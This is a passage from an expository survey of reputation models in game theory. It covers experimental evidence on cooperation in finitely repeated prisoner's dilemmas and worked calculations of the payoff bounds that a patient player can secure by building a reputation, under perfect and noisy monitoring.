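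The entrants and lenders may have been learning from past play rather than reasoning about types. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests a model in which short-lived players learn from earlier periods, and some long-lived players understand this and "teach" them by behaving well, or aggressively, early on. Rosenthal had proposed something similar for the chain-store game. The study used one-shot games to measure what share of people are honest or aggressive by nature, rather than inferring that share from the behavior the model was meant to explain.

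The teaching model did modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for mistakes on some 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of lending and entry games. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, revised the teaching model and found that the revised version fitted much better than the standard equilibrium models. They estimated that most long-lived players anticipated how the others would learn. Teaching is much the same as reputation building for the long-lived player, who gives something up now to change what others expect. The teaching model differs in its observers, who need only extrapolate from past play.

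### Partners, strangers and a computer

In the prisoner's dilemma, the most direct test is to vary how likely people are to meet a tit-for-tat player. Andreoni and Miller did this with a computer. Each of their subjects made 200 choices under one of four conditions, which Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) describe in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

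- Partners played 20 games of ten rounds, each with one person.
- Strangers changed partner after every round.
- Two further groups played like the partners, but knew that they might be facing a computer programmed to play tit-for-tat. The chance was 50 per cent for one group and 0.1 per cent for the other.

The numbers were small. The session that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed had 14 subjects.

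Cooperation was highest in the group with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer and lowest among strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of the subjects in each of the three repeated-game groups cooperated in the first round. Cooperation in these groups stayed above 50 per cent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 per cent in the last round. Cooperation among strangers was under 30 per cent in the final ten rounds. Kreps and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, and the effect of the computer shows that beliefs about the opponent matter.

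The 0.1 per cent group did not differ significantly from the partners, who had no chance of facing a computer. This does not show that a tiny doubt is enough to sustain cooperation, because both groups were playing against people and may have thought it quite likely that the other person was a genuine cooperator. That belief would have been reasonable, since Andreoni and Miller found that some strangers were still cooperating after 200 rounds, even though they had no reputation to protect.

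Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, tried to separate reputation building from altruism by comparing 20 one-shot games with two games of ten rounds. People cooperated more in the repeated games, where cooperation started above 50 per cent, but some also cooperated in the one-shot games. Cooper and colleagues estimated that 12 to 13 per cent of their subjects were altruists. They concluded that neither explanation was enough alone, because reputation cannot explain cooperation in one-shot games and altruism could not account for how much people cooperated in the repeated ones.

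Reputation building did not explain the long games well either, because cooperation fell too slowly. Each player earned 800 if both cooperated and 350 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 1,000 and the other player nothing. With two rounds left, a self-interested player can gain 200 by defecting immediately, or cooperate and keep the chance to gain 650 by exploiting an altruist in the last round. She should therefore cooperate only if she thinks the probability that her partner is an altruist is at least 200/650, or about 31 per cent. If players initially put that probability at 12 or 13 per cent, a record of cooperation can raise it to 31 per cent only if about two-thirds of self-interested players defect before the ninth round. Cooper and colleagues observed a much slower decline in cooperation.

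Higher cooperation between partners than between strangers also doesn't by itself show that anyone is pretending to be an altruist. Some altruists want to cooperate only if the other person does. They may not dare to in a one-shot game, but in a ten-round game they can risk one bad round to find out whether the other player is like them. Cooper and colleagues show that repetition can therefore increase cooperation even if every self-interested player defects from the start.

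Cox and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when players have less room to pretend to be a different type. In their version of the game, one player moves first in each round and the other responds. Embrey and colleagues report that first movers in one condition saw how their partner had played in an earlier experiment. If cooperation depends on doubt about the second mover's type, it should fall when that doubt shrinks, but it rose. Some doubt may have remained, since past play cannot reveal a person's type for certain, but the increase is still hard to reconcile with the standard model. Cox and colleagues suggest that people plan to copy their partner until a chosen round and then defect, and that they choose the round by roughly guessing their partner's plan, without working through what the partner believes about them.

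### What people learn from playing again

Early experiments gave conflicting results on how experience affects cooperation. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 games of ten rounds, with a new partner in each game. On average, subjects' intended first defection came in round 9.2 of the 13th game, but in round 7.4 of the 25th. They seemed to be slowly discovering backward induction. In Andreoni and Miller's partners group, however, the first defection moved later, from before round two in the first game to after round five in the last.

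*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) largely resolves the conflict by re-analysing five experiments with 340 subjects and adding a new one. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so many of them defect early. With practice they settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate as long as the other player does until a certain round, and defect from then on. This makes the first defection later. But once most people play this way, a player earns more by defecting slightly before their partner, so the threshold moves to earlier rounds. An experiment can show either trend, depending on which process is faster given its payoffs and number of rounds.

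Embrey and colleagues also examined why people cooperate more in longer games. A popular explanation is that people cannot reason backwards through so many rounds. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, because the gains from it last longer while the loss from trusting a defector stays the same. A player therefore needs less confidence that her partner will play tit-for-tat before she does better by playing it herself than by defecting throughout. For one set of payoffs in the data, she must think this at least 87 per cent likely in a two-round game, but only 35 per cent likely in a four-round game. In the new experiment, Embrey and colleagues varied the length of the game while holding this threshold constant, and about as many people cooperated in the first round of the long game as of the short one. So difficulty in reasoning backwards is probably not the main reason people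 cooperate more in longer games.

Players' foresight does seem limited in another way. Kagel and McGee (2016) had people play in teams of two and studied the teammates' conversations. Teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and then defect one round earlier, without considering that their opponents might be planning the same thing. This helps explain why cooperation unravels in small steps instead of collapsing at once.

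Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) found more direct evidence of learning. They made some subjects' payoffs random without changing the averages. This doesn't change the equilibrium for players who care only about average payoffs, but the subjects with random payoffs were slower to learn to cooperate early and defect late.

Some people keep cooperating even after long experience of the game. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Initially, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 per cent of the players never defected first, although this cost them a good deal of money. This is difficult to explain by confusion after so many games, or by reputation building, which should stop before the last round.

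### Imitating people who really exist

The evidence fits best with a population that contains many real cooperators, along with self-interested people who learn from experience that imitating cooperators for a while benefits them. This keeps the central idea of the reputation models but makes it less surprising. Observers need not consider the commitment type a remote possibility, because they have met such people. Andreoni and Miller found that subjects' beliefs about the chance of meeting an altruist might match the actual chance, and subjects' stated beliefs in the strategic teaching experiments were also very accurate. The experiments give much weaker support to the claim that a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a commitment type can transform behavior, because subjects who start with so little trust in each other are very hard to find.

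If real cooperators are common, one can try to arrange dealings so that people find out whether they have met one while little is at stake. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice, fixing the total stakes but varying how much of them fell in each round. When the first round is small, a player gives up little by cooperating in it, whether the goodwill is real or faked. In their model, raising the second round's share of the stakes leads more people to cooperate in the first, but beyond a certain point mutual cooperation in the first round is increasingly likely to be followed by a defection in the second. Players earn most when the second round is worth one and a half to two times as much as the first, and the experiment confirmed that starting small is best.

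## Calculating what a patient player can guarantee

Each of the 1982 models covered a particular game with particular commitment types and needed its own long argument. Fudenberg and Levine found a more general method by calculating only how much a patient player could be sure of earning, which is easier than working out how the players would behave.

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a sequence of short-lived opponents. Each opponent sees all past play, and both sides move simultaneously in every period. If opponents assign positive probability to the type that always takes the Stackelberg action, the normal type's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is above a floor, called a reputation bound. This floor approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

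In the product-choice game, a patient firm of known type can earn anything from 1 to 2, depending on the equilibrium. If customers have a small doubt about its type, the firm earns close to 2 in every equilibrium.

### Counting surprises

The proof works by supposing that a firm gives high effort in every period, even if that is not its best strategy, and counting how many customers could decline the high-priced product.

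A customer declines only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most 1/2. When high effort follows, Bayes' rule divides the belief in the commitment type by that chance, so the belief at least doubles. In every other period the belief stays the same or rises. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, puts the whole history into one formula:

belief after t periods of high effort = μ ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ)

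Here f₁ is the probability the first customer assigned to high effort, f₂ the probability the second assigned, and so on. A belief cannot exceed 1, so the product of these probabilities cannot fall below μ. Therefore, at most log μ ÷ log(1/2) of them can be 1/2 or less.

If μ = 1/100, six surprises raise the belief to at least 64 per cent. A customer who is at least 64 per cent sure that the firm always gives high effort must think high effort is more likely than not, so she buys the high-priced product, and at most six customers ever decline.

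The firm earns 0 from each customer who declines and 2 from each of the others. Early payoffs weigh most, so the worst case is that the six customers who decline come first, which gives the firm a payoff of 2δ⁶. The normal firm could always choose this strategy, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least 2δ⁶.

| Probability μ | Most customers who can decline | Floor at δ = 0.9 | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
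|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in a million | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A lower bound below 1 on the firm's payoff adds nothing, because the firm can earn at least 1 by always shirking. At δ = 0.9, a 1% prior probability that the firm is the commitment type raises its guaranteed payoff barely above 1, and a smaller probability doesn't raise it.

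The size of the doubt matters much less for a patient firm. At δ = 0.99, reducing the probability μ of the commitment type from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the firm's possible shortfall from 2, from 0.12 to 0.35. Wolitzky points out that the shortfall is roughly proportional to (1 − δ) × log μ, so it can be small even when μ is far smaller than 1 − δ. The order of the two limits still matters because, for any given δ, the floor on the firm's payoff disappears if μ is small enough. The floor therefore holds "however small the doubt" only if the firm is patient enough for that doubt.

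The counts of 3, 6 and 9 match the numbers of exposed final markets in the chain-store game with b = 1/2, where each surprising fight also at least doubled the belief. But we cannot tell from the theorem when customers will decline.

The count does not depend on what the other types do. Mailath gives the example of customers who also suspect that the firm gives high effort only in even-numbered periods, or that it will do so until some date and shirk from then on. Such a customer might decline after years of good service, but the high effort that followed would still surprise her, and that surprise would count towards the same total of six.

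The theorem also assumes little foresight. According to Wolitzky, customers need only respond sensibly to some theory of how a normal firm behaves, and the firm need only respond sensibly to them. The customers must be short-lived, however, because a customer who expected to return might have reasons to decline even when she expected high effort.

The count can also be too pessimistic. Suppose customers think the firm is either normal or committed to high effort, and nobody randomises. Customers then buy the high-priced product until the first period in which they expect a normal firm to shirk. If the firm gives high effort in that period, they conclude at once that it is the commitment type. Mailath shows that the firm then earns at least 2δ, whatever the value of μ, which is 1.8 at δ = 0.9, compared with 1.06 in the table. Customers take longer to reach that conclusion when they expect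 a normal firm to give high effort some of the time, or when they think the firm could be any of many types.

### Noisy results and the limit on prediction errors

Suppose that customers see only whether a restaurant's meals are good, and that a meal is good with probability p = 0.9 after high effort and q = 0.3 after low effort. The simple count no longer works, because even a restaurant that always chooses high effort serves a bad meal one time in ten. If customers expect a normal restaurant to choose low effort, a good meal triples the odds that the restaurant is the commitment type, and a bad meal divides those odds by seven.

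In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to such cases. If the firm always gives high effort, customers' belief that it is the commitment type can fall after a bad meal but tends to rise. They proved that, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, only a limited number of customers will expect results very different from those of high effort. The limit depends on μ and the noise but not on δ or the equilibrium, so a patient enough firm can still count on a payoff of nearly 2.

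Their proof used advanced probability theory. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a shorter one that also gives explicit figures. It measures how wrong a forecast is by its relative entropy. If an outcome x has a true probability P(x) and a customer gives it probability Q(x), then

error = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

The error is zero when the forecast is exactly right, and large when the forecast gives a low probability to outcomes that happen often. The logarithms are natural.

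Mailath and Samuelson present the following argument. Before the first meal, customers have an implicit forecast of the whole sequence of meals. This forecast is an average over the firm's possible types, with weight μ on the commitment type. The forecast probability Q(x) of any sequence x is therefore at least μP(x), where P(x) is the probability of x when the firm always gives high effort. So P(x) ÷ Q(x) is at most 1/μ, and the error is at most −log μ, which is about 4.6 for μ = 1/100.

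The error in forecasting a sequence of meals equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each meal from those before it. The expected errors of all customers therefore add up to at most 4.6, no matter how many customers there are. Each customer who declines uses up part of that 4.6.

A customer who thinks high effort is no more than 50 per cent likely gives a good meal a probability of at most 0.6, halfway between 0.9 and 0.3. The true probability is 0.9, so her error is at least 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. On average, at most about 4.6/0.226, or 20, customers decline. The firm loses 2 from each, with a weight of at most 1 − δ in its overall payoff, so the floor is about 2 − 40.7 × (1 − δ). This is 1.59 at δ = 0.99 and 1.96 at δ = 0.999.

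When customers see effort directly, each one who declines has an error of at least log 2, or 0.69. Dividing the allowance of 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, so the entropy method implies that at most six customers decline, which matches the direct count.

### Earning more than a firm of known type could

Noise also limits what a firm can earn when everyone knows it is normal. Mailath gives the highest equilibrium payoff as

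2 − (1 − p) ÷ (p − q).

High effort costs the firm 1 and raises the chance of a good meal by p − q, which is 0.6 in the example. To make the effort worthwhile, a bad meal must cost the firm at least 1/0.6 = 1.67 in lost future business. But even with high effort, the firm serves bad meals 10 per cent of the time, so it loses at least 0.167 per period on average and its payoff cannot exceed 1.83.

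If the doubt about the firm's type is 1 per cent, the reputation floor exceeds this once δ is above about 0.996. The table compares the floor with the ceiling for three kinds of monitoring.

| What customers see | Most who decline, on average | Ceiling if the type is known | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort itself | 6.6 | 2 | 1.87 | 1.99 |
| Meals, p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 | 20 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.96 |
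| Meals, p = 2/3 and q = 1/3 | 81 | 1 | Below 1 | 1.84 |

In the last row, meals are such weak evidence of effort that no system of punishments can sustain good service. Mailath and Samuelson report that if everybody knows the firm is normal, the only sequential equilibrium has low effort in every period. But if customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't normal, a very patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of 1.84. Noise reduces the payoff a firm can guarantee, but it can reduce even further the highest payoff available to a firm whose type is known, so a reputation may be most valuable when results are weak evidence of effort.

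Customers who know a firm is normal have to punish it for bad luck, since nothing else would keep its effort high. If they think it may be the commitment type, they expect high effort anyway and can attribute a bad meal to chance. This advantage is temporary for a normal firm, because customers learn its type once they have seen enough noisy results.

### Commitments to a mixture of actions

The firm would do even better if it could commit to choosing high effort with a probability slightly above one half in each period. Customers would still buy the high-priced product, and the firm would earn 2 in about half the periods and 3 in the rest. Its average payoff could be arbitrarily close to 5/2, though at exactly one half customers would be indifferent between the two products. The noisy version of the theorem also covers these commitments, because the effort level that customers see is a random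 signal of the firm's rule. If customers give some probability to types that follow such rules, the payoff that a patient firm can nearly guarantee rises from 2 to 5/2.

Only a very patient firm can reach that target. Mailath and Samuelson consider a type that gives high effort two-thirds of the time, which earns 2⅓ from customers who recognise it. Customers start to decline when a firm gives high effort only half the time, and they need many observations to tell such a firm from this type. If μ for this type is 1 per cent, a firm that imitates it may face 81 declined sales on average. Imitation therefore guarantees 2.17 at δ = 0.999 but only 0.71 at δ = 0.99, where always giving high effort guarantees much more.

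For a type that gives high effort 51 per cent of the time, the same calculation allows up to about 23,000 declined sales. Firms with realistic patience therefore have little chance of reaching the limit of 5/2, which also depends on customers suspecting a rather peculiar kind of firm.

### A guaranteed payoff does not guarantee good conduct

The theorem shows what the firm can earn by always giving high effort, but it does not imply that the firm will do so, and the firm often has a better option. Mailath explains that under noisy monitoring, a firm with a good reputation gains by shirking occasionally, because customers cannot be sure that it did.

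Li and Pei (2020) show in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* that a patient normal firm can earn nearly 2 without giving high effort nearly all the time, even when customers see every action. They calculate how often such a firm takes the Stackelberg action, weighting each period by its share in the firm's payoff. In the product-choice game with the payoffs used here, their formula allows any frequency from one-third to 1.

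One-third is the lowest frequency of high effort that earns the firm 2 on average. In some periods the firm gives high effort with probability 1/2, which is just enough for customers to buy the high-priced product, and it earns 2.5 on average. In the others it shirks, customers buy the low-priced product, and it earns 1. If two-thirds of the periods are of the first kind, the firm's average is 2, and it gives high effort in one period out of three.

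Li and Pei construct equilibria that come as close to this as one likes. The firm alternates between runs of high-priced sales, in which it sometimes shirks, and spells of low effort and low-priced sales, which bring its average back down to 2. It reveals quite early that it is normal, so the belief that it is the commitment type falls to zero and stays there, but the firm still earns the payoff the theorem guarantees.

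Customers do much worse, averaging about 1.33 per period. They would earn 3 from constant high effort and 1 if the firm always shirked. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, observes that most reputation results concern only the patient player's payoff and make no sharp prediction about the welfare of the players it deals with. A firm's long success is therefore weak evidence that it served its customers well, and finding out whether it did requires looking at its actions.

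More demanding customers can improve the worst case. If they bought the high-priced product only when they thought high effort at least 80 per cent likely, the lowest frequency of high effort would rise from one-third to two-thirds. Li and Pei conclude that a government could raise this frequency by taxing the high-priced product or subsidising the low-priced one, because either policy makes customers more demanding. In the chain-store game, a small subsidy to entrants makes a reputation-building monopolist fight more often in the worst case. If the subsidy is large, however, entrants come in whatever the monopolist does, so it has no reason to fight.

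The lowest frequency of high effort also depends on how much of the firm's record customers see. Pei (2023) proves in an online appendix that this frequency is strictly higher when each customer knows only how often the firm took each action in a fixed number of recent periods than when customers see the entire record, as in Li and Pei's result.

### When customers can refuse to deal

In the product-choice game, a distrustful customer buys the cheaper product, and later customers still see how hard the firm worked. In many markets, though, a distrustful customer stays away. Fudenberg and Levine warned that their result needs changing when the two sides do not move at the same time, because different plans of the long-lived player may then look the same to observers.

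Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a purchase game. A customer decides whether to buy, and if she does, the firm chooses its effort.

| | Firm earns | Customer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Customer does not buy | 0 | 0 |
| Customer buys, firm gives high effort | 1 | 1 |
| Customer buys, firm gives low effort | 2 | −1 |

The firm would like to commit to high effort and earn 1. But even if customers think it may be the commitment type, there is a sequential equilibrium in which nobody ever buys and the firm earns 0. Each customer thinks low effort is more likely, so she doesn't buy. The next customer learns nothing from this and does the same. The entropy proof bounds customers' total forecasting error, but a customer who expects no sale and sees none makes no error, so the bound doesn't limit how many customers can refuse to buy.

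The chain-store game also has one side moving first, but the monopolist's reputation is safer there because a sceptical entrant comes in and gives it a chance to show that it fights. In the purchase game, a sceptical customer doesn't buy, so the firm can't show how it would behave. Whether a newcomer can earn trust by good conduct therefore depends partly on whether the people who distrust it will see that conduct.

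In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identify the option to refuse as one ingredient of situations in which a concern for reputation harms the player who has it, even if observers think the Stackelberg type possible. The counting argument can also fail when a relationship can end for good. In the setting of *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), even a very patient player cannot be sure that good conduct now will often bring favorable responses later. The paper recovers the Stackelberg payoff by adding two conditions. The future must matter enough, after allowing for exit, to sustain the Stackelberg action in some equilibrium, and the ways opponents' beliefs guide their play must be restricted.

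Observers may also see an action without seeing the reasons for it. A doctor's record may show that she prescribes antibiotics to a third of her patients, but not whether those patients needed them. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study a long-lived player who receives private information before each action. This player can gain a reputation for how often it takes each action, though not necessarily for taking it in the right cases. It can still secure its Stackelberg payoff if observers can statistically distinguish the commitment types and if, roughly, no other rule that produces the same mix of actions suits the player as well as the Stackelberg rule. A doctor who gained by prescribing to the wrong third of her patients would not meet the second condition, and her prescribing rate alone would not earn her patients' trust.

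## Choosing which types observers think possible

Reputation models assume that observers think certain unusual types are possible. The analyst usually chooses those types, and in some games a different choice leads to a completely different prediction.

### A suitable type for almost any outcome

Fudenberg and Maskin proved that uncertainty about types can support almost any outcome in a long repeated game of known length, if the unusual types are chosen to suit that outcome. However unlikely these types are, they can be designed so that some sequential equilibrium of a long enough two-player game gives the players close to any chosen feasible payoffs on average, provided each player's payoff is above the minimum the other can hold them to.

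For example, suppose that a public lottery precedes each round of the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −1. With probability 60 per cent, the lottery's instruction is for both players to cooperate. Otherwise, it is for Row to cooperate and Column to defect. If both obey, Row averages 0.2 per round and Column 1.2.

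Suppose now that each player has a 10 per cent chance of being a committed type, which obeys the lottery as long as both players have done so and defects forever after any disobedience. A normal Row who disobeys earns at most 1.5, and then nothing. If he obeys with n rounds left, he can expect 0.2n against a committed Column and loses at most 1 against a normal one. Obeying is therefore better if 0.1 × 0.2n − 0.9 is above 1.5, which means n must be above 120. The same calculation for Column gives a threshold of 20 rounds. A game of 1,000 rounds therefore has an equilibrium in which both players obey for at least the first 880, even though the lottery heavily favours Column.

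| What players think possible | Average payoffs in a very long game (Row, Column) |
|---|---|
| Row always cooperates | 0, 0 |
| Row plays tit-for-tat | About 1, 1 |
| Either player obeys the lottery | About 0.2, 1.2 in one equilibrium |

The first row is zero because Column's best reply to someone who always cooperates is to defect, so a normal Row gains nothing by imitating that type.

In some games, players can hold each other to payoffs below what they would earn in an equilibrium of the stage game. Supporting payoffs that low takes a more elaborate type. For most of the game, this type punishes any departure from the agreed path for a fixed number of periods, then returns to the path. In a transitional phase near the end, it does not respond to new departures, but in the last phase it punishes an opponent who made one during the transition. The last two phases have a fixed length, so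 they hardly affect the average payoff in a long game.

Tit-for-tat therefore explains cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma only if there is reason to expect that type rather than another. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how believable the type behind it is.

### Why the choice matters less with short-lived observers

Against short-lived opponents, the reputation lower bound on a patient firm's payoff requires only that the right type have positive probability. Adding the lottery type, or many others, therefore does not lower the bound. Mailath and Samuelson add that complicated types cannot raise it in this setting, so it is enough to consider types that follow the same rule every period.

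This reply answers Fudenberg and Maskin only in part, because their players are both long-lived. It also fails if observers give the right type zero probability. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) studies a patient player who lacks commitment whatever its type. In its trust game, the results for commitment types show only that this player earns between zero and its Stackelberg payoff, and they do not guarantee that it can reach the Stackelberg payoff.

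### Ordinary players with unusual beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz show that a type like tit-for-tat need not be irrational, which weakens one reason to doubt that observers would consider it possible. For any commitment type in a finitely repeated game, they construct a "twin", a player who is free to do anything and maximises the sum of his stage-game payoffs. The twin's beliefs leave him only one reasonable plan, which is to do what the commitment type does.

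The twin of the tit-for-tat type is unsure of his own payoffs. He thinks his opponent is probably normal, but he believes that his choices significantly affect his payoff only if the opponent is one of several rare types. He therefore plans for those types, which Weinstein and Yildiz choose so that tit-for-tat is his only sensible plan.

The additional types can have a very small total probability. If Column gives the twin a probability of 1 per cent, the prior probability can be 98.99 per cent for the pair of normal players, just under 1 per cent for the twin facing a normal Column, and about 0.01 per cent for all the additional types together. The normal players then face the same strategic problem as in the original model.

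The construction needs considerable uncertainty about payoffs. If everyone knows that the payoffs are close to those of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect throughout, however long the game. The construction also relies on players who do not know their own payoffs, and Weinstein and Yildiz leave open how much of the result would hold if they did. The beliefs become very intricate in long games.

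This result makes commitment types easier to justify, but it doesn't help anyone choose among them, because every plan has an equivalent, including the plan of obeying a lottery that favours Column.

### A type that keeps its word

A reputation for one fixed action can suit a player poorly if the player's circumstances change. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) consider a firm in *A reputation for honesty* whose cost of high effort is low in half of all periods and high in the rest. Only the firm sees the cost. The table gives the firm's payoff first.

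| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort at low cost | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High effort at high cost | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Low effort | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A firm known for always giving high effort would earn an average payoff of zero, no better than a firm that nobody trusts. It would average 0.5 if it could announce its effort each period and be believed, choosing high effort when the cost is low and low effort when the cost is high.

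The commitment type here is an honest type. It chooses its announcements to suit itself, but it must then do what it announced if it can. The normal type can announce one thing and do another. Customers see the current announcement and a record of whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient firm of either type earns at least close to its best commitment payoff in every equilibrium, on two main conditions:

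- Any action, or combination of actions, is sometimes the only one available. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, for example, or an inspection may rule out bad work.
- When the firm makes its announcement, it nearly always knows which actions will be available. If it is unsure, any action it might announce has some chance of proving impossible.

A firm's freedom to choose its effort level can harm its reputation. If both effort levels are always available, an honest firm might never announce high effort. Customers who heard such an announcement could then conclude that the firm was not honest, and there are equilibria in which both honest and normal firms earn zero. When high effort is sometimes the only option, an honest firm must sometimes announce it, so customers can no longer take the announcement as proof of dishonesty. A customer who still doesn't believe it must think that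 a normal firm is likely to break its word, so she will think the firm is more likely to be honest if it keeps its word.

The second condition matters because observers can't tell a lie from bad luck by looking at the record. Fudenberg and colleagues cite Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses in its newly acquired foreign operations wiped out the surplus and made the bonuses hard to pay.

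The result still holds if customers see the record of kept promises with some noise, but it can fail if they see every past action and announcement. In one example, the normal type's best commitment payoff is above 1.8, but in some equilibrium it earns only 1.75 even when it is very patient. When customers see this much detail, the normal type must make the announcements an honest firm would make, as well as keep them, and an honest firm with different payoffs may announce things that do not suit the normal type.

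### When observers expect too much of a committed firm

Observers may think the right type is possible and still explain a good record in some other way. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) gives the example of a central bank whose low inflation people attribute to favorable economic conditions. Vong makes the argument first in the product-choice game with noisy results, then in a general model. The restaurant from the previous section serves good meals 90 percent of the time after high effort and 30 percent after low effort. Customers understand this, but they think that a restaurant committed to high effort would serve good meals 91 percent of the time.

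No restaurant can achieve 91 per cent. If customers correctly anticipate how a normal restaurant behaves, its record will therefore fit the normal type slightly better than the commitment type, and over time customers will stop believing that it is the commitment type. Vong concludes that the whole gain from reputation then disappears, however small the error. A patient restaurant would earn at most 1.83, which is also the most it could earn if its type were known.

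The entropy argument from the previous section contradicts this conclusion. Suppose that the restaurant always gives high effort. If customers understood the commitment type correctly, their forecasting errors could add up to at most 4.6. Their mistake raises that limit by about 0.0006 for every meal, which is the relative entropy between 90 and 91 per cent. Each customer who declines still adds at least 0.226 to the total. In the long run, at most about one customer in 380 can decline, so a very patient restaurant is guaranteed at least 1.99 in every equilibrium.

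Customers do lose their belief that the restaurant is committed, but this lowers its payoff only slightly. While the restaurant exerts high effort, that belief falls only if customers expect a normal restaurant to exert high effort too, and in that case they buy the high-priced product anyway. If they started to expect shirking, a single high-effort meal would, on average, reverse the decline from more than a thousand earlier meals. Vong infers from the vanishing belief in commitment that the restaurant's payoff cannot exceed the upper bound for a known type, and the mistake seems to be in that inference.

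Larger errors are a different matter. The same calculation gives the payoff that a very patient restaurant can guarantee by always giving high effort:

| Good meals customers expect from a committed restaurant | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 2.00 |
| 91% | 1.99 |
| 95% | 1.82 |
| 98% | 1.25 |
| 99% | Below 1 |

At 95 per cent, the guarantee is slightly below the ceiling for a known type. If customers expect near perfection from a committed restaurant, the guarantee can become worthless, because they take an honest run of 90 per cent as evidence against commitment.

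Vong also uses the entropy argument to give a condition under which the full gain remains. The firm must be able to produce, by some mixture of actions, the results that observers expect from a committed firm. For example, suppose customers think a committed restaurant gives high effort 55 per cent of the time, and they again overrate its high-effort meals by one percentage point. They then expect 63.55 per cent of its meals to be good. A normal restaurant can match that figure by giving high effort 55.9 per cent of the time.

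In Vong's example, customers want only a good meal, so they do not care why they expect one. Vong contrasts this model with one by Deb and Ishii (2025), in which the same signal indicates good conduct in some circumstances and bad conduct in others. Customers in that model may predict the signals perfectly and still have no reason to trust the firm.

### When a player also knows something else that matters

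Good conduct can also reveal unwelcome facts. Pei (2020), *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, studies a patient player who knows a lasting fact that affects the observers' payoffs. An earlier draft, Pei (2018), gives the example of an incumbent firm that knows whether its market is good for entrants. If the incumbent fights, an entrant loses 1 in a bad market but still gains 1 in a good one. An entrant that stays out earns nothing.

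A record of fighting should deter entrants if they think the market is bad. But if they believe incumbents fight mainly in good markets, each fight makes entry look more attractive. An incumbent in a bad market then has to choose between showing that it fights and showing that the market is bad.

A tiny probability of the commitment type is no longer enough to guarantee the payoff bound. Suppose that the always-fight type exists only in bad markets. An entrant who expects a fight, and cannot tell this type from a normal incumbent in a good market, stays out only if the commitment type is more likely. If μ is 1 per cent, the bound is guaranteed only if entrants assign a probability below 1 per cent to a normal incumbent in a good market. Pei proves that if observers' best reply to the committed action depends on the hidden fact, and commitment types are rare enough, then for some payoffs of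 the patient player there is an equilibrium in which it earns clearly less than its commitment payoff.

The guarantee holds again if good conduct is easier for the players whom observers want to deal with. In Pei's version of the product-choice game, high effort costs a high-quality firm less than a low-quality one, and customers want to buy only from a high-quality firm that works hard. If customers initially believe the firm is more likely than not to be high quality, a patient firm of either quality can secure the payoff it would get if it always worked hard and customers trusted it, however rare the commitment type is.

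If customers are more pessimistic and commitment types are rare enough, Pei's model also predicts what the firm does. A high-quality firm always works hard. A low-quality firm chooses at random, at the start, whether to work hard forever or never. If 40 per cent of firms have high quality, about two-thirds of the low-quality firms imitate them, so customers who see high effort think the two qualities are equally likely. A firm that shirks even once reveals its low quality and permanently loses its customers' trust, so firms behave more consistently when customers are pessimistic.

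### Checking the type behind a track record

An employer that has paid every promised bonus for ten years might be a type that always pays, one that pays whenever it has the money, or one that pays when doing so is cheap. These types would act differently in a year of losses, so workers who rely on the record should first specify which type they have in mind.

The workers also need a reason to think that their chosen type exists, beyond the convenience of assuming it. The reason could be a binding rule, or the owner's record of keeping promises elsewhere when breaking them would have been more profitable.

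Finally, the workers should ask what else could explain ten years of bonuses. If profits were high throughout and skilled staff would have left without the bonus, an ordinary employer would have paid it too. In that case, the workers should look for a year when paying was expensive and check whether the employer paid.

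## Checking what observers can see and how long a reputation lasts

The lower bound on a patient player's payoff applies to the payoff expected before the first period. People who judge a track record usually arrive later, rarely see the whole record, and often don't know how long the relationship has lasted. By the time they arrive, the player may have no reputation left to protect.

### Why noisy results wear a reputation out

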